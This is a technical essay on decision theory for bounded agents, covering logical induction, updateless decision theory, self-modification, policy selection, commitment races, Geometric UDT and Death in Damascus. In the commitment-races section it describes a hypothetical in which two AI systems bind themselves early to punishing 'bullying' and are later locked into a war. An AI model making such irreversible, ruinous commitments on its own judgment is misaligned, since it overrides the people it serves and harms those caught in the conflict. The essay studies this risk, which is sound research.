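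Demski and colleagues add that the inductor has no suitable notion of an observation. Thinking changes an agent's beliefs even when it sees nothing new, so they treat its whole list of prices as the observation and a policy as a function from price lists to actions. But an inductor prices only finitely many statements each day, and a statement listing all of tomorrow's prices would be much longer than any of them. The agent therefore has no probabilities for its possible future states.

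### Changes of mind as ordinary updates

Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution, Bayesian logical induction, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. The method starts with an inductor whose prices obey the basic laws of probability. It keeps the prices of short statements, apart from rounding, and assigns new prices to statements too long for the inductor to price, including every statement of the form "tomorrow's price list will be $Q$".

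Conditional on such a statement, the agent must give each φ the price $Q[\varphi]$ that it has on the list. Today's price must also equal the average over tomorrow's possible lists:

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_{Q} P_{n-1}(\text{tomorrow's list is } Q)\; Q[\varphi]$$

Suppose φ has a price of 0.5 today, and tomorrow's list has a 40% chance of pricing it at 0.8 and a 60% chance of pricing it at 0.3. The average is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, which matches today's price. If the price rises to 0.8, the agent has simply updated on the new list. Further thought then resembles ordinary evidence, and UDT can have a policy for it.

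However, the equation also holds if the agent is certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. The agent would then give zero probability to changing its mind, so conditioning on such a change wouldn't make sense. Its ordinary beliefs, though, would probably allow for price changes. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are incomplete. They suggest adding others, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values, and conjecture that some version of these would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier built a version of UDT on logical induction, but it wasn't very good and led to no tiling theorem.

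### Learning which promises to believe

A different approach leaves out the market and applies a similar standard directly to choices. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

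- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other gives 0.4 for certain. The digits average about 0.5, so a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9 falls short by about 0.4 per test. After 100 tests the total shortfall is about 40, and the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis. If a hypothesis recommends the digit and promises only 0.49, the rewards match the promise on average, so the agent can't reject it forever and must eventually estimate its own reward to be at least 0.49. The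 same is true of every promise below 0.5. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must receive about 0.5 on average, which it can do only by almost always choosing the digit.

If the certain option paid 0.6 instead, the agent would learn to take it, which seems right for anyone who can't calculate the digit. Standard decision theory recommends only calculating the digit and then choosing. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't say what the agent should do the first time, and they argue that no theory could identify the best use of limited computing power for every problem.

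The agent also learns to maximize the reward of the present decision, regardless of how that affects later ones. The theory is therefore an awkward basis for judging self-modification, whose main effects usually come later.

### Adding up the errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* combines these bounded agents with Eisenstat's construction in an attempt to prove the third theorem of Demski and colleagues for agents that don't know every mathematical truth. The manuscript has no named author or date, though it cites a paper from September 2025. Without an author's record or a published version to support it, its value depends on whether the proofs are correct.

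Its first results do. Besides shortfalls in faith, it allows the agent some doubt about action coordination and about its own decision procedure. The edit $m$ can then look better than the best ordinary action only by the sum of three errors:

$$E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = m) \;\le\; \max_a E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a) + \varepsilon_{\text{faith}} + \varepsilon_{\text{coordination}} + \varepsilon_{\text{procedure}}$$

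The last two come from a simple lemma. If two descriptions of the agent's behavior agree except when it has made a certain mistake, their expected utilities differ by at most the sum of the mistake's probabilities under the two descriptions, multiplied by the range of possible utilities. In the button game, where payoffs run from $0 to $10, a 1% chance of the mistake under each description allows a difference of up to $0.20. If the other two errors are also $0.20, the agent would pay at most $0.60 to rewire itself.

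The manuscript then argues that these errors vanish on average as the agent gains experience. The agent repeatedly faces the same two situations and chooses a response to each. Some hypothesis recommends the best pair of responses and predicts almost its full value, so a bounded inductive agent can't keep ignoring that hypothesis. If each pair has a stable average value that the agent's tests reveal, the agent's average loss from choosing worse pairs approaches zero.

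The next step is weaker, because the manuscript treats this loss as the error in the agent's faith. The loss measures how well the agent chooses, whereas faith is about how well it expects to choose, so an agent could choose perfectly and still doubt itself. Something like the self-trust theorem would have to connect the two, and the manuscript doesn't show how.

A similar problem affects the other errors. The lemma uses the probability of a mistake given that the agent takes a particular action, which can be high even if mistakes are rare. If the agent makes a mistake 0.1% of the time and takes some action 0.2% of the time, it could be making a mistake half of the times it takes that action. To show that such probabilities shrink, the manuscript assumes that the action's probability doesn't approach zero. But it also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, which gives every action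 the agent won't take a probability of zero in the limit, so the proof as written doesn't cover those actions. Where the manuscript needs sensible beliefs conditional on such actions, it relies on the additional conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would be enough.

The main theorem also requires one response to be best whatever the agent does in the other situation. This excludes the button game, where the two presses have to match. A variant relaxes part of this requirement, but the agent's actual response must still be best in every case.

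The manuscript claims that its conditions on the agent's learning are necessary as well as sufficient. Its argument mainly shows that a trader could exploit an agent that violated them, which doesn't establish that such an agent would want to rewrite itself.

### Exploration

Another version of the theorem drops the requirement that one response always be best. Instead, the agent commits to keep trying every pair of ordinary responses, but less and less often. In the button game, it might try a mismatched pair on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If each test costs $10, the 1,000 tests in the first million rounds cost an average of one cent per round.

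On those rounds, though, the agent has a strong reason to edit itself. If the schedule tells it to press green and then red, it will get nothing, whereas an edit that forces the second press to be green is worth $10. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* warns that exploration breaks the paper's argument for tiling, which requires the agent always to take the option it rates highest. The manuscript avoids this difficulty only by averaging the agent's preference for edits over all rounds, which isn't possible for an agent that decides only once.

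### Rare mistakes and permanent edits

An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making mistakes. For example, if an agent strongly prefers a bad edit only on rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on, its average preference for bad edits approaches zero because those rounds become rarer. But if the agent can make a permanent edit, it may replace its original rule on the first of those rounds.

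Suppose that from round 100 onwards, an agent's chance of making a ruinous permanent edit on round $t$ is $1/t$. Both this chance and its average over rounds approach zero, but the probability that the agent gets through round $T$ unharmed is $99/T$, or about 0.01% after a million rounds. If the chance is $1/t^2$ instead, the agent has a 99% chance of never making the edit. A theorem that protects against permanent mistakes would have to show that the total risk is small, which is a much stronger requirement than showing that the average risk approaches zero.

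If a logical inductor's prices are badly wrong on day 23, it can recover by setting new ones on day 24. But an agent that rewrote itself on day 23 based on those prices might be unable to undo the change.

Experience is also little help with permanent edits, because the agent never sees their full consequences. The manuscript's answer relies on fine-grained fairness. The agent can learn what an edit is worth by giving the response the edit would force, without making the edit, and it can safely repeat this as often as it likes. This only works if the fairness assumption is true, since these trials would not reveal whether hard-wiring the response damages something else in the agent.

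### When one inductor should trust another

The manuscript also assumes that the agent and its edited successor use the same prices. If the successor ran its own inductor, the proof would need a way for each to value the other's judgments. The manuscript leaves this problem open.

According to the MATS profile, Demski's recent work starts with two inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress by AI. Demski wants to know when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this, because it concerns an inductor's opinion of its own future prices.

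In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) suggests that an agent could use logical induction to judge how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before finding a proof either way. An inductor can also learn to rely on someone else's mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. Once Hardy has verified enough of them, he begins to trust the rest, even those whose proofs are far beyond him. In the corresponding theorem, an efficient program lists one provable statement a day. The inductor's price for each day's statement approaches $1 as the days pass, however long the proofs are.

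This kind of trust depends on the source staying reliable. A program that listed a thousand theorems and then began to list falsehoods wouldn't meet the theorem's condition. The inductor might go on believing it until refutations arrived, which could take a great deal of time if the proofs are very long.

Philosophical questions may be harder still, because there may never be a proof to check. If two inductors use the same theorem prover, their prices will converge to the same value for every statement it proves or refutes. For a statement it never settles, each inductor's price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, but the two values can differ, and no later proof will show which inductor to trust.

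## How much an agent should work out before fixing its policy

When some of an updateless agent's uncertainty is mathematical, it isn't obvious which beliefs it should use as its prior. A logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, so an agent that relies on them to fix its policy very early may commit itself to acting on absurd beliefs. If it calculates first, it may learn something that makes it abandon a policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

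### Evidence about a coin

For the fruit grower, choosing a policy from the prior and updating on the forecast lead to the same actions. A variant of counterfactual mugging that Demski and colleagues discuss shows when the two methods lead to different actions. As before, a predictor asks for $10 after heads, and after tails pays $100 to an agent that would have handed over the $10. In this variant, the coin may be biased, and the predictor first tosses it several times as a demonstration.

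Suppose the predictor picks at random between a coin that lands heads 95% of the time and one that lands heads 5% of the time, and the demonstration is long enough to show which coin it picked. The agent has to plan what to do if the demonstration is mostly heads and the toss that counts is also heads.

If the predictor takes the evidence into account, then after tails it asks what the agent would have done if the same demonstration had been followed by heads. The plan then matters only when the coin favours heads. In those cases paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. In general, if the probability of heads after the demonstration is $h$, paying is worth

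$$100(1-h) - 10h$$

dollars, which is positive only if $h$ is below 10/11, or about 91%.

Now suppose the predictor ignores the evidence. After tails, it imagines a fresh demonstration with a randomly chosen coin, and pays $100 if the agent would hand over the $10 after seeing that demonstration and then heads. Planning to pay after a mostly-heads demonstration costs 0.5 × 0.95 × $10 = $4.75 on average. It earns $100 when the real toss is tails and the imagined demonstration is mostly heads, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 = $25 on average. The agent should therefore pay regardless of what the demonstration shows.

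So an updateless agent acts as if it had updated unless it sees a reason not to. Here the reason is that its response to one demonstration affects what it receives after a different one.

This rule is hard to define for computation. With a coin, the agent can list the possible tosses, give each a probability, and check whether its response to one affects its payoff after another. But a calculation has only one possible result, and it is unclear what a predictor would do if arithmetic were different. The agent must also think about predictors to find out whether it has a reason to ignore a result, and doing so may give it the knowledge it should have ignored.

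Uncertainty about which mathematical axioms hold cannot replace uncertainty about what a calculation will return. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that used a kind of logical inductor that is given no proofs, and attributes its failure to confusing these two kinds of uncertainty.

### A digit of π in place of the coin

Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. The predictor asks for money if the digit is odd, and rewards an agent that would have paid if the digit is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit assigns 50% to each case and would commit to paying. Once it has calculated that the digit is odd, paying would benefit it only if the digit were even, which is mathematically impossible.

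Demski imagines the predictor coming back every week with the same digit, asking for $100 if it is odd and offering $10,000 if it is even. Calculated from the prior, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 every week, even in week 500. If the digit is odd, the agent has by then paid $50,000 and received nothing. Demski expects that many people who would pay at first would eventually feel they were wasting money on a world that never existed.

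Some commenters did not share this intuition. One compared the weekly visits to a single visit from a predictor who asks for a recurring payment. Repetition does not change the calculation, and Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already have the intuition.

A second example is more worrying because the problem lies in the prior itself. Suppose an agent assigns a 1% probability to living in a world run by lizards, who pay $10,000 to any agent that would refuse the predictor on Earth. With the original stakes of $10 and $100, paying on Earth is worth 0.99 × $45 = $44.55, while refusing is worth 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. The agent therefore refuses, and it will keep refusing even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard. If it had chosen its policy after learning that it was on Earth, it would have paid.

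An agent learning about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, and a broad prior will include many strange possibilities like this one. A commenter suggested that worlds that punish a policy might balance out worlds that reward it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that updates could also base its behavior on a strange belief, such as that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that a UDT agent has both this problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to deal with.

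### Letting early beliefs choose the policy

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a compromise in which the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes as input the inductor's prices from a much longer run and returns an action.

Suppose the short run takes a minute, the long run takes an hour, and the digit of π takes half an hour to calculate. The agent chooses its policy while both answers still look equally likely, so it commits to paying. It can also decide to use the later prices wherever they help, such as when someone offers a prize for naming the digit.

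The same method handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An agent that works out the forecast before choosing will treat it as settled and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. If the agent instead does a short calculation that the predictor can repeat, and then commits to taking only the opaque box, the predictor fills it.

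It is hard to decide how short the first run should be. If the digit takes only 30 seconds to calculate, a one-minute run is too long. A ten-second run would be short enough, but the agent would then have to base all its other policies on worse beliefs as well. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" and offered no principled way to set the time.

One commenter suggested adding an even earlier stage to choose how to use the early one. Soto replied that extra stages protect the agent from more kinds of harmful knowledge but also make it rely more on its earliest and silliest beliefs.

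The method might still give some reflective consistency. Demski expected that a policy would rarely choose to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could check the inductor's predictions of what the other policy would do and then do the same. But the agent would be stuck with its first choice of policy. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to rewrite itself.

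*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) attributed the problem to the fact that thinking longer is a kind of updating. Ideally, an agent's early beliefs would allow for everything it might later work out, so that a policy chosen early would respond well to later conclusions. They would at least have to show how unreliable they were, so that the agent would know to wait. Nobody had found early beliefs like this. Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction is an attempt to supply them, but its conditions remain incomplete.

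Soto and Demski hoped their 2023 version of UDT, built on logical induction, would combine the benefits of learning and commitment. According to Soto, the framework instead made the conflict between learning and commitment look more fundamental, and left what the agent should update on as a free parameter.

### Why no stopping point is free

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every choice of what to update on has drawbacks. Knowing the digit of π helps in some situations and hurts in others. An agent that could foresee all the situations could avoid these drawbacks. For example, if it knew that the digit would be useful only on a quiz show, it could commit to calculating the digit there, answering the question and then forgetting the digit. But an agent usually doesn't know which facts will matter or how.

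An agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to use can't benefit from both its knowledge and committing beforehand. If that decision depends on what it has learned, the agent has already lost the benefit of committing beforehand. Otherwise, it is following a policy that it chose in ignorance.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so knowing more can't make it act inconsistently. Soto agreed, and said the trade-off is about letting *actions* depend on information. The agent has to decide from its prior which actions should depend on which facts. If the prior is poor, the agent may decide badly and have no way to change its mind.

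Another commenter proposed that an agent update on calculations but not on observations. The agent would then pay when the predictor tosses a coin, but refuse when the predictor uses a digit of π that the agent has calculated. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that one can always separate calculations from observations, but worried more that agents using a different rule would exploit this one. The commenter was willing to accept some losses, which is reasonable if predictors seldom use mathematical facts. However, the proposal gives up reflective consistency, because before calculating the digit, the agent would still pay to bind itself to paying the predictor.

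Soto's argument covers agents with any prior, in any environment. In practice, an agent might find that whole areas of knowledge are safe to explore. Soto mentions unpublished work by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, in which updateless policies do well in the long run and aren't very hard to compute. That work assumes that there isn't too much information the agent would be better off without.

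### Commitment races

An agent that waits to fix its policy can do worse than one that commits first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Suppose that if only one swerves, she loses 1 and the other loses nothing, and that if neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, so each wants to commit first.

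Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents can have an incentive to commit before they have thought enough. In a game of Chicken, an agent that has worked out that its opponent will drive on has a reason to give in. If it instead commits to driving on before working this out, and the opponent predicts the commitment, the opponent has a reason to give in. The advantage therefore depends on whether an agent commits before it works out what its opponent will do, not on which agent commits first in time. When both agents reason this way, they can both commit to driving on and crash.

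Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each commit, after a little thought, to punishing anyone who bullies them. They use different standard formulas for dividing things fairly, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. One objection is that capable agents should foresee them. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure is to commit early, when an agent may not yet know enough to foresee them. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. But a program, unlike a person, can bind itself by changing its code, and it may give less weight to its reputation.

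UDT has an advantage in such contests against an agent that updates, because it chooses its policy without waiting to see what others do. Between two UDT agents, Demski wrote in 2019, the contest becomes "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Two agents that go back to their earliest beliefs have no reason to expect those beliefs to match, so they can't rely on a common prior to coordinate their choices the way a single agent can.

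One way to discourage early commitment is to punish it. In the discussion of Soto's essay, a commenter suggested that the drivers first try to agree on a coin toss to decide who swerves, so each loses 0.5 on average. If one driver has already committed to driving on, the other should drive on too, just often enough to make committing worse than the coin toss. With the payoffs above, the chance of a crash must be over 5%. At 6%, the committed driver loses 0.6 on average. The other driver loses 0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.54, compared with 1 for always swerving, but expects to face fewer committed opponents. Soto replied that an opponent with a different idea of fairness might punish this response in turn.

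Greater intelligence doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Soto compares it to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first held that an agent could resist such influence by committing before it simulated its opponent. It soon acknowledged a potentially fatal flaw, and now expresses only the hope that the method would keep small disagreements from becoming disasters.

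### Revising the prior later

Agents may be pushed to commit early, so it matters how they respond when they find they overlooked something. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, discuss an agent that thinks of a possibility it had never considered. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of that possibility, then follows the plan that looks best from that prior.

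In one version of Chicken, a predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first. She plans to always drive on, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor drive on, and it occurs to her for the first time that the predictor might be crazy and drive on no matter what she plans.

Suppose she decides that she should have given this a probability of 20%. Always driving on then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Swerving whenever the predictor drives on has a loss of 1, because even a normal predictor would foresee that policy and drive on. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, but she would keep driving if the probability were below 10%. In both cases she uses the prior she should have had and does not update on what the predictor has just done.

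A normal predictor can exploit this by driving on if it foresees that doing so will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. A closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing to that predictor, but she would crash into a crazy one. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always follow the plan that is best under its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They think following the best plan matters more.

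They also suggest when an open-minded agent might want to rewrite itself as a closed-minded one:

- being open-minded takes more computing power;
- the agent expects that it would come to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse;
- others treat the two kinds of agent differently, perhaps because a closed-minded one is easier to simulate.

The game with Alice is an example of the last, so open-mindedness doesn't guarantee reflective consistency in the kind of situation that makes commitment attractive.

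Macé and colleagues set aside uncertainty about mathematics. Demski extends their idea by treating an agent as unsure which prior is correct. *Seeking Collaborators* describes this as aligning with an unknown prior, whereas ordinary updatelessness aligns with a known one. Suppose the designers of an AI have narrowed the prior that people would endorse to two candidates, and the AI will be able to tell which is right. The designers would want it to find out and use the right one, rather than follow a compromise between the two forever.

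One rule Demski considers is to apply UDT with beliefs that lag behind the agent's current ones but eventually take in everything it learns. With the weekly predictor, the agent would pay for a while and then stop. An agent that stopped after ten weeks would lose $1,000 if the digit was odd and gain $100,000 if it was even, an expected gain of $49,500 under the original prior.

But each later refusal gives up another $4,950 by that prior, so an agent that still trusts the prior would pay to bind itself to continue. Demski answers that the agent may not trust the prior, because it can expect its later beliefs to be better. Soto objects that the agent still has to choose between learning and commitment each time the predictor asks, and that accepting some offers and refusing others only divides the losses between the two. Demski thinks the two views are compatible.

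### Bargaining between possibilities

Demski also suggests a way to decide when to stop paying. Suppose the predictor will come five times, and the agent starts with $500. Instead of averaging its final wealth over the two cases, the agent multiplies the amounts together:

| Payments | Final wealth if odd | Final wealth if even | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
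| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The product is highest if the agent pays twice. An agent that used the average instead would pay all five times, even though this would leave it with nothing if the digit was odd.

This is an application of the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of what each side gains over having no agreement. Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, develops the idea into a decision procedure. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the agent follows the policy $\pi_d$ that an updating agent would choose. The agent picks

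$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \prod_i \big(E_i(u \mid \pi) - E_i(u \mid \pi_d)\big)$$

where $E_i$ is the expected utility according to hypothesis $i$.

Demski's main example is an AI that will learn within seconds whether people value puppies or rainbows, and at first considers the two equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows produces 100 units of value if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies produces 90 if they value puppies. Making whatever people turn out to value has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of only 50, so UDT chooses to learn.

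The result changes if people care equally about what the AI would have made in the other case. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". They aren't easy to rule out, since someone might care about what happens inside a simulation or a mathematical structure that describes the other world. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, because rainbow-lovers value the rainbows in both cases, while making what people turn out to value is still worth 95. A UDT agent would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies.

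Geometric UDT doesn't ignore the puppy hypothesis in this way. The updating policy gives each hypothesis its own world, and in this example neither can gain unless the other loses, so the agent keeps that policy. If puppies were easier to make in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, both hypotheses could gain by swapping. A commenter noticed that the formula needs one correction, because two losses multiply to a positive number, so making nothing would score (−90) × (−100) = 9,000.

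Another commenter thought that always making rainbows was right, since people with either set of values wouldn't care which world they lived in and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that being unsure of one's true values is different from half-valuing both things. Demski thinks an AI should do well by the true values, whichever they are. But Geometric UDT does worse than UDT if people really value rainbows, producing 100 units instead of 200. It guarantees each hypothesis at least what updating would have given it, with a lower average than UDT.

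This also limits how stable the procedure is. Demski notes that its choice maximises expected utility under some prior, but generally not under the agent's honest one. An agent that still judged its successors by the honest prior would therefore prefer to go back to ordinary UDT.

Whether the agent pays also depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. Suppose "odd" and "even" are separate hypotheses in a single counterfactual mugging. Paying lowers expected utility under "odd", and nothing the agent does under "even" can make up for that loss, so it refuses. If one hypothesis covers both cases, paying raises expected utility under that hypothesis, so the agent pays.

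Two hypotheses with exactly opposite utilities also cause a problem. They can't both gain, so the product of gains can't rise above zero, even when a policy would help every other hypothesis and leave these two unaffected. In a very broad set, every hypothesis has an opposite, so any policy that improves on updating for some hypotheses makes others worse off. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning methods and suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values.

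## How predicting one's own act changes its evaluation

Most agents discussed so far have compared their options as if each option's value stayed the same during the comparison. But an agent that knows itself well will start to guess what it will choose. If a predictor has already acted on a forecast of that choice, the guess is evidence about the agent's situation, so it changes what each option seems to be worth.

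### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took their example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book is based on perfect predictions, so Death will be waiting in whichever city the man chooses.

Suppose survival is worth 1,000 and the trip costs 1. Let $x$ be the man's credence, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo. He must give the same probability to Death being there. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed and calculates

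$$U(\text{Aleppo}) = 1000(1-x) - 1 \qquad\qquad U(\text{Damascus}) = 1000x$$

If he is sure he will stay, staying looks worth 0 and fleeing looks worth 999. If he is sure he will flee, staying looks worth 1,000 and fleeing looks worth −1. The two options look equally good only when $x$ is 0.4995, and each then looks worth 499.5.

An EDT agent expects to die either way, so it compares −1 for leaving with 0 for staying, and stays. A UDT agent also stays, because it can't escape Death in either city and staying saves the cost of the trip.

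In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways a CDT agent might stop going back and forth. It could ignore what it has learned about its own plans, keep revising them until Death arrives, or give up after a while and go to the city that looked better in its last calculation. It could also settle on a degree of uncertainty about its own choice at which neither city looks better.

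Skyrms modelled how deliberation might reach that point. As Khan (2023) explains in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, the agent's credence moves towards the act that currently looks better, at a rate proportional to the difference in expected utility. Here this gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,\big(U(\text{Aleppo}) - U(\text{Damascus})\big) = k\,(999 - 2000x)$$

for some positive constant $k$. If a stray thought pushes $x$ up to 0.52, staying looks worth 520 and fleeing 479, so $x$ falls again. If $x$ drops to 0.48, fleeing looks better and $x$ rises. The tie is stable as long as the agent changes its mind gradually. An agent that jumped to complete confidence in the better-looking city would swing between the two forever.

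### Forecasts that confirm themselves

Now replace Death with a friend who also predicts perfectly and will travel to whichever city the man chooses. Meeting the friend is worth 1,000. Going to Aleppo looks worth $1000x - 1$, staying looks worth $1000(1-x)$, and the two tie when $x$ is 0.5005. This tie is unstable, because

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,(2000x - 1001)$$

and any distance from the tie grows. At 0.51, Aleppo looks worth 509 and Damascus 490, so the man leans further towards Aleppo until he is certain of going. At 0.50 he leans the other way and ends up staying. A tiny change in his initial guess decides what he does.

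This hardly matters when the outcomes are worth 999 and 1,000. But if meeting in Aleppo were worth only 100 after the cost of the trip, the two choices would be tied when the probability of his going to Aleppo was 10/11, or about 91%. A man who began 95% confident of going to Aleppo would conclude that he should go, although he could have had 1,000 by staying. He would also have no reason to change his mind afterwards, like the person with two drawers who puts the key in the worse one because she expects to search there. An EDT agent would compare 100 with 1,000 and stay in Damascus.

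### Decisions an agent can stand by

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable act. An act is ratifiable if no alternative looks better on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because someone who has decided to take one box expects it to be full and sees that taking both would add $1,000. The test can rule out every option, as it does for the two cities when Death is the predictor, or allow both, as it does when the friend is the predictor.

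Jeffrey and Eells both wanted to repair EDT. Eells argued that an agent's act stops being evidence of bad news once the agent knows its own motives. Simon Huttegger combined this idea with Skyrms's dynamics to make EDT agree with CDT. Khan shows that the two then agree in Newcomb's problem, but not reliably in Death in Damascus.

In Newcomb's problem, let $d$ be the probability that the box is full if the agent takes one box, and $c$ the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. EDT recommends taking both once $d - c$ is below 0.001. As the agent learns its motives, $c$ and $d$ approach each other, so it always ends up taking both. In Death in Damascus, let $c$ be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man flees, and $d$ the probability that Death is there if he stays. EDT recommends fleeing only if $c + d$ is below 0.999. Here too $c$ and $d$ approach each other as he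 learns his motives, but his choice depends on the value at which they meet, which this doesn't determine. If they start at 0.99 and 0.01 and meet at 0.5, he stays. If they meet at 0.4, he flees.

Causal decision theorists have disagreed about what to make of the tie. Arntzenius (2007) holds in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. In his version of CDT, an agent deliberates until its credences about its own acts stop changing. Such a resting point exists if the credences change continuously. A predictor could remove that guarantee by paying an agent if it is even slightly uncertain about its own act and nothing if it is certain, but Arntzenius thinks the laws of physics probably rule out such a predictor.

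The philosopher James Joyce agrees that the agent should deliberate until it reaches the tie, because its beliefs don't take account of everything it knows about its own choice until then. But he allows it to take either act from there, even one it knows it will regret. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) tentatively sides with Joyce and argues that the proposal by Arntzenius and David Wallace often relies on miscalculated expected utilities.

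The tie is harder to accept in an example by Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he doesn't want to die. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and he thinks he is 95% likely to be one if he presses and 5% likely if he doesn't. If $x$ is his credence that he will press, CDT values pressing at $5 - 90x$ and refraining at 0, so the two tie when $x$ is about 5.6%. Egan and many others think Paul simply shouldn't press the button.

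It is also unclear what an agent does at the tie. Schwarz distinguishes two views of indecision. It may be a psychological state in which some chance process inside the agent selects the act, or it may be only the agent's uncertainty about what it will do. On the second view, the man can reach 0.4995 and still not know where to go.

After the man has decided, CDT and EDT largely agree. Once he is certain he is going to Aleppo, he is also certain that Death will be there, so both theories now give the trip a value of −1. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco states more generally that once an agent updates on its act, its credences about what the act would lead to collapse into the ordinary conditional probabilities. So while he is still choosing, the man knows that he will soon value his choice as an EDT agent does now.

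Yudkowsky and Soares show how much an agent can lose by ignoring this. They offer the man a coin whose toss even Death can't predict. Letting it choose the city would give him an even chance of surviving. But a CDT agent at the tie values each city at 499.5, so it also values a toss between them at 499.5 and won't pay anything for the coin, even though it is certain that it will die without it.

### Making money from a CDT agent

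*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who could profit from this way of reasoning. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Any box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money, so buying one is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT agent therefore declines. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that she predicted he would take box 1 or box 2, and $p_0$ that she predicted neither. Box 1 is full with probability $p_0 + p_2$, and box 2 with probability $p_0 + p_1$. These probabilities sum to at least 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Buying that box looks worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

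Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. She can't guarantee that he loses money just by charging him a fee to undo the purchase, because a buyer who foresaw this might not buy at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer guarantee a loss by adding an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He foresees that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

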